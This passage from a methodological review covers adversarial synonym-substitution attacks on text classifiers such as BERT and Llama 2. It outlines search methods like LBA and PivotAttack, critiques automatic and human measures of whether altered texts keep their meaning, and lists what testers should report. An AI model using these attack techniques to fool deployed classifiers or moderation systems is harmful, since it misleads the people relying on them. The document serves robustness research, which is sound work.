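Fewer replacements did not always mean more fluent text. The quality part of LBA's score gives half of its weight to low coverage, a quarter to sentence similarity and the rest to grammar and perplexity. When Guo and colleagues moved most of the weight to grammar and perplexity, coverage on short film reviews rose from 12.4% to 15.5%, but perplexity fell from 207 to 189. One of LBA's published successes replaces only two words in a restaurant review of about 48 words. It changes the description of the service from "top notch and prompt" to "top buttocks and expeditious", and Llama 2's classification changes from positive to negative.

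Guo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood the altered texts. At the lowest query limits, it answered yes for 68% of the long film reviews altered by LBA, 38% of the short ones and 16% of the news items. Coverage was 14% for both the short reviews and the news, so something besides the number of replacements must have affected the answers. Without figures for the original texts, it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the substitutions.

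*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text and looks for a small set of words that keeps the prediction the same. It leaves a candidate set of words in place, hides other words at random and counts how often the label stays the same. It adds words to the set until the label is unchanged at least 85% of the time, then replaces the words in the set with synonyms. For a review that praises "one great character interaction", it first picked "great" and then added "character". This search uses up to 80% of the queries.

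With BERT as the target and a limit of 100 queries, PivotAttack succeeded on 9.7% of Yelp reviews with a coverage of 1.0%, and on 47.5% of short film reviews with a coverage of 5.9%, or about one word per review. Its average sentence similarity on Yelp was 0.995, only slightly above the 0.993 or 0.994 of five rival searches, as expected when hardly any of the text changes. Liang and colleagues do not report perplexity.

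These figures look far better than LBA's, but they come from a different kind of test. Both papers ran the search of Maheshwary and colleagues against BERT on short film reviews with 100 queries:

| Source of the figures | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 93.6% | 27.2% |
| Liang and colleagues | 36.6% | 5.3% |

The gap most likely exists because Liang and colleagues cap coverage and count any attack that exceeds the cap as a failure. Their ablation fits this. When they chose the words at random instead of searching for them, success against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on short film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp, while coverage stayed almost the same. So the search raised the success rate, and the cap kept coverage low.

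Tests of explanations are slow to run, so it is safer to start the search from the original text and cap coverage. If time runs out, this search reports a failure, whereas one that starts from a heavily altered text may return a text whose meaning differs from the original.

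## Checking the altered texts and reporting the result

The tester must check whether each altered text means the same as the original and reads naturally, whichever search method produced it. Automatic measures can screen thousands of texts, but each misses some kinds of problems, so people should read at least the texts used to calculate the main result.

### What the automatic measures miss

Coverage depends on which words the tester counts. The invented review "The service was slow and the food was cold" has nine words, of which seven are distinct and four are not stop words.

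| Edit | Share of all words | Share of distinct words | Share without stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow → sluggish | 1/9 (11%) | 1/7 (14%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| was → seemed, both times | 2/9 (22%) | 1/7 (14%) | 0 |

The second edit has twice the coverage of the first by one count and zero coverage by another. Coverage also doesn't measure whether an edit preserves meaning, since replacing "slow" with "quick" would give the same figures as replacing it with "sluggish".

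Sentence similarity can stay high even when the meaning reverses, as in Morris's antonym attack. BAE requires a much higher sentence similarity than BERT-Attack, but when Hauser and colleagues asked people in 2021 to rate how well substitutions kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, BAE's averaged 1.85 and BERT-Attack's 2.55. Across the substitutions from all four attacks in the study, higher similarity did go with a higher chance of acceptance, so the score still helps somewhat in comparing texts.

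Perplexity penalises rare words even when they are correct. If a new word is $k$ times less likely than the old one and nothing else changes, the perplexity of a text of $N$ tokens rises by a factor of

$$k^{1/N}$$

Suppose a test replaces "itching" with the medical term "pruritus" in a 20-token symptom description. If the new word is 100 times less likely, perplexity rises by 26%. Replacing "knees" with "hips" would hardly change perplexity, so the substitution that changes the meaning gets the better score. In a 200-token text, "pruritus" would raise perplexity by only 2%.

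Language models can also score altered texts too leniently. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) measured fluency with XLNet, a 2019 language model. They subtracted the original text's score from the altered text's, so zero means the two are equally fluent. DeepFool, an attack that often produces incoherent sentences, scored −0.7 and 0.5 in two tests on restaurant reviews, higher than TextFooler, which scored −1.6 and −2.8 although its texts were far more readable. They had first tried a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it accepted texts that were little more than word salad.

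### A survey of 378 readers

Attack papers have often relied on very few readers. By the count of Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, the papers that introduced TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack used two or three each. Their own survey had 378 participants and covered nine attacks on DistilBERT. The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words, including more than 3,000 altered ones with coverage of up to 40%. The questionnaire had three parts:

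1. Each participant read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They judged the sentiment, the grammar, how clear the meaning was, and whether a computer had altered the text. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. They read four more altered texts and were told how many words had changed in each. They then picked that number of words.
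3. They compared those four texts with the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammatical errors and whether they had kept the meaning.

| Judgement | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment matches the dataset's label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| A computer altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Clarity of meaning, 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |
| Meaning of the original kept, 1 to 4 | not asked | 2.11 |

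Dyrmishi and colleagues call an altered text valid if people still give it the original label. By this standard, 28% of the altered texts failed, but participants also disagreed with the label of 11% of the original texts, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points. Participants chose the original label for 55.4% of BAE's texts, little better than guessing, and for 85.9% of TextFooler's, close to the figure for unaltered texts. Yet they suspected a computer's involvement in 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, which suggests that an altered review can keep its sentiment and still read unnaturally.

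Texts with more replaced words looked more suspicious, were less clear and kept less of the original meaning, but validity did not vary significantly with coverage. Errors could still accumulate without changing validity, because a reader can often recognise a negative review even in very poor English. The low-coverage texts also all come from successful attacks, and some may have needed only one replacement because it reversed the sentiment, as when "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". A better test would alter the same texts at several levels of coverage and ask people about each version.

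Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants found fewer grammar errors in texts with more changes, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found more. They attribute this to a difference between people's idea of grammar and the software's rules, but a coding mistake seems more likely. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that it has no errors, but the analysis appears to count "yes" as a report of errors. Participants suspected a computer in 44.6% of the altered texts to which they answered "yes" and in 73.0% of those to which they answered "no", which makes sense if "no" means bad grammar. BERT-Attack also had the fewest errors of the nine attacks by this question, but the most when participants could compare its texts with the originals. If the answers are reversed, both participants and LanguageTool found more errors in texts with more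 changes.

In the third part, participants compared the altered texts with the originals, which avoids this problem. They said that the changes had added errors to 40.6% of the texts, whereas the LanguageTool software found errors in only 17.7% of altered texts. Native or bilingual speakers saw added errors in 45.0% of texts, compared with 31.7% for people with limited working proficiency, so a check on grammar needs fluent readers.

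### How many altered texts keep the meaning

Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether texts altered by successful attacks on a sentiment classifier were good paraphrases of the originals, how natural they read, and what sentiment they expressed. The crowdworkers saw the original text only for the paraphrase question. The attacks succeeded partly by what Xu and colleagues call "cheating", which meant actually turning positive reviews into negative ones or the reverse. This was most evident on short restaurant reviews.

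Their results also give the strongest support for automatic measures, since sentence similarity and the XLNet score mostly agreed with the crowdworkers. However, the crowdworkers judged only the three best of the six attacks, which excluded DeepFool and the incoherent texts that XLNet had scored well. Of those three, TextFooler produced texts that read about as naturally as unaltered reviews. Xu and colleagues allowed it at most seven replacements in reviews that averaged 34 words, which may explain why its texts fared much better than in the 2023 survey.

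The estimate by Hauser and colleagues that 96% to 99% of attacks fail to preserve the meaning comes from ratings of single substitutions. For each of the four attacks, crowdworkers saw 100 substitutions in fragments of 11 words, with the changed word highlighted. They rated whether the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A substitution counted as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5, or "somewhat agree". If $a$ is the acceptable share and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks with $i$ replacements, the estimated share of valid attacks is

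$$\sum_i p(i)\,a^i$$

For TextFooler, $a$ was about 0.24, so a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 6% chance, and a text with three has a 1% chance. The average estimate over all successful attacks was around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

Hauser and colleagues think the estimate is too high, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes than the ratings of individual changes suggest. But it could be too low if the bad substitutions cluster in a few texts. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but three quarters of TextFooler's substitutions fall below the threshold, so most texts with several replacements probably fail.

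Judges' scores may depend as much on the wording of the question as on the attack. In 2019 Jin and colleagues asked judges whether each of TextFooler's altered texts was similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 for short film reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people asked to compare two whole texts give high scores because they do not look closely for the few words that differ.

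Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, showed people both texts with the changed words in colour. The participants rated TextFooler's texts from 1 (very close to the original) to 5 (very different). Only 17.1% of 603 film reviews and 9.8% of 1,800 customer reviews were rated "very close". To compare these studies, one can convert each average to a scale on which 0 is the worst possible rating and 1 the best:

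| Study of TextFooler | What people judged | Average rating | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Similarity of two texts, 0 to 1 | 0.91 and 0.86 | 0.91 and 0.86 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Meaning kept in the whole text, 1 to 4 | 2.47 | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Meaning kept after one highlighted change, 1 to 7 | 3.47 | 0.41 |
| Tonni and colleagues | Closeness with changes in colour, 1 (best) to 5 | 2.94 and 2.82 | 0.52 and 0.55 |

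The 2020 ratings by Morris and colleagues come to 0.57 on the same scale. The studies used different texts and target models, and a rating halfway up one scale may not mean the same as a rating halfway up another. But TextFooler scored near the middle in four independent studies, far below its score in the paper that introduced it.

### Names, endings and foreign words

Tonni and colleagues also compared changed names, wrong grammatical forms and foreign words to see which substitutions people dislike most. One customer's imported cables "from the us and china" became "yarn from the us and porcelain", and another's "next full years bill" became "next holistic aged lois". Reviews with a changed name averaged 3.12, compared with 2.82 overall, and only changed names had a statistically significant effect. The three kinds together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so people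 mostly objected to other things.

Tonni and colleagues then took the 449 customer reviews with the worst ratings (4 or 5) and ran TextFooler again with filters against all three kinds of change. The new ratings were better for 247 of the texts. Some of this improvement would probably have occurred without the filters, because the first ratings were noisy and texts chosen for a bad rating tend to do better the second time, when part of the bad rating was chance. They also report that the average over all 1,800 reviews improved from 2.82 to 2.54, but this figure uses the new version of a text only where it had a better rating, so the average could not have become worse. A fairer test would have people rate the old and new versions together and would keep all the new ones.

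The improvement had no clear relationship to Flesch reading ease, a formula that scores a text by the length of its sentences and words:

$$206.85-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Replacing one word with another leaves the first fraction unchanged, so it can change the score only by changing the number of syllables. By this measure, "While i toy tennis" is as easy to read as "while i play tennis".

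### Language models as judges

Paying readers to judge the altered texts is slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask a language model instead. In 2026, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood the texts from their LBA search and had it label them.

| Texts | Correct label for the original | Correct label for the altered text | Altered text fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|
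| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| News items | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

For news, the substitutions lowered the share of correct labels by only two percentage points, but GPT-4o fully understood less than a sixth of the altered items. The label is the item's topic, such as sport or business, and a few intact words are enough to recognise it. Reporting only the share of correct labels would therefore make these texts look almost undamaged.

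Labels from ten volunteers gave similar results. They chose the original sentiment for 70.4% of short film reviews and 90.6% of long ones, though these reviews came from searches with a higher query limit. Nobody compared GPT-4o's claims of understanding with those of people. When GPT-4o gives a wrong label, the meaning may have changed, or GPT-4o may have made a mistake, since substitutions can mislead it just as they mislead the target model.

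*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool from October 2026 that applies a similar check to the edits themselves. The tool makes one kind of edit at a time from a catalogue of 68, including typing errors, changed spacing and WordNet synonyms that match the word's meaning in context. For most kinds of edit, the same text, settings and random seed always produce the same result, so different research groups can test identical edits.

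Tran had the language model Llama-3.3-70B judge whether edits kept the meaning in 313 pairs of texts. The model judged the meaning to be the same in 100% of pairs with formatting changes, 74% of pairs with word changes and 15% of control pairs, where the edits deliberately changed the content. Tran also measured how many characters had changed, to check that the model was not simply approving nearly identical texts.

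The evaluation measures each edit separately, but the published rates combine whole families. The word family includes synonyms, dropped apostrophes and merged words, so 0.74 is not a rate for synonym substitution alone. The pairs came from only six texts, and no people checked the judge's verdicts. At least one looks wrong, since the judge accepted "What is the capital of France" and an edited question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as the same. The tool makes edits easier to reproduce, but a tester still has to check the synonyms in the texts under test.

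### A grading test with faulty substitutions

An unchecked substitution can make a model look unstable when its answer is right. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used the language model Qwen 2.5-72B to grade students' short answers to science questions. They altered the answers in several ways, including typing errors, paraphrases and synonyms, and compared the model's grades with those of human graders. Synonym substitution reduced the model's performance most.

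They then examined two answers that the model had accepted before the substitution and rejected afterwards. One question asks what happens when someone closes a switch in a circuit, and the expected answer is that the motor runs. The substitution changed a student's answer from "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off". The model was right to reject the new answer, because it is wrong.

The second answer explained why topaz is harder than other minerals. After substitution, it included the claim that topaz "cannot get scratched by none others them same materials". The model rejected the altered answer for identifying the wrong mineral, quartz, though quartz appears in neither version. The garbled text may have exposed a real fault in the model, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats a well-formed synonym.

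Deng and colleagues acknowledge that changes of meaning and grammar may explain the drop. Their own results support this, because paraphrases, which can change the wording at least as much, had a negligible or slightly positive effect. If the model were merely sensitive to unfamiliar words, paraphrases should have lowered its performance too. Two examples are not enough to tell how much of the drop came from bad substitutions. To find out, someone would have to read and regrade a random sample of the altered answers.

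### An audit of 200 texts

The following invented example shows how much such a check can change a result. A stability test on 200 texts reports that 120 explanations are unstable, a rate of 60%. Readers then check the 120 altered texts and reject 45 because the meaning has changed or the text is too garbled to understand. That leaves 75 unstable explanations, and the tester can calculate the new rate in two ways:

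$$\frac{120-45}{200}=37.5\%\qquad\qquad\frac{120-45}{200-45}=48.4\%$$

The first calculation treats the 45 rejected texts as failed searches. It is the safer main result because it counts a search as successful only if the test found an acceptable alteration that changes the explanation. With 200 texts, its 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 44%.

The second calculation removes the rejected texts. It assumes that those texts would have turned out like the other 155 if the substitutions had been better. This is doubtful, because a search may have resorted to bad substitutions where good ones did not change the explanation. A tester who reports 48.4% should therefore state the assumption and also give 37.5%.

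Better still, the tester can search the 45 texts again with the rejected substitutions excluded. If the search found acceptable alterations for 15 of them, the rate would be 90 out of 200, or 45%. If there are too many texts to read, the tester can check a random sample. If readers accept 25 of 40 sampled texts, the estimate is again $60\% \times 25/40 = 37.5\%$, with a wider margin of error.

Readers should first see the altered text alone and judge whether it is clear and natural. They should then see it beside the original, with the changed words marked, and judge whether each change keeps the meaning. The first step should include some unaltered texts for comparison, since participants in the 2023 survey suspected a computer's involvement in 21% of such texts. The second step should include a few pairs with an obvious change of meaning, to identify readers who approve everything. Readers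 should not know how the model's output changed, because knowing this might influence what they accept.

In a test of explanations, the substitutions must preserve the symptoms or other details as well as the label, so the people checking specialist texts need to know which details matter.

One reader per text is too few. When Tonni and colleagues had three people rate the same 300 customer reviews, all three gave the same rating for only 7% of them. A yes-or-no question and a majority vote reduce the effect of individual mistakes. If each reader is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three readers is right about 90% of the time.

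### What to report

An average can hide changes in both directions. Tran mentions an edit that swaps words such as "their" and "there", which hardly changed the average accuracy of several language models but changed about 50 answers on each. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A report should therefore include results for individual texts as well as averages. Someone who wants to judge or repeat the test needs to know:

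- how many texts the test attempted, how long they were, and how many searches failed
- the target model and, in a test of explanations, the explanation method and all its settings
- where the candidates came from, which filters the test used and at what thresholds, and which words it protected
- the search method, the order of replacement and the budget
- the number of replacements per text and the coverage, with a statement of which words count
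- sentence similarity, with the name of the encoder, and perplexity and grammatical errors for both the original and the altered texts
- the measure of change in the output, the success threshold, and the results of repeat runs on unchanged texts and of random edits at the same coverage
- the number of readers, their fluency and relevant knowledge, the exact questions, how often they agreed, and how they judged the untouched texts
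- the number of unstable results before and after the readers' check, with the denominator of every rate
- all original and altered texts, including those that the readers rejected
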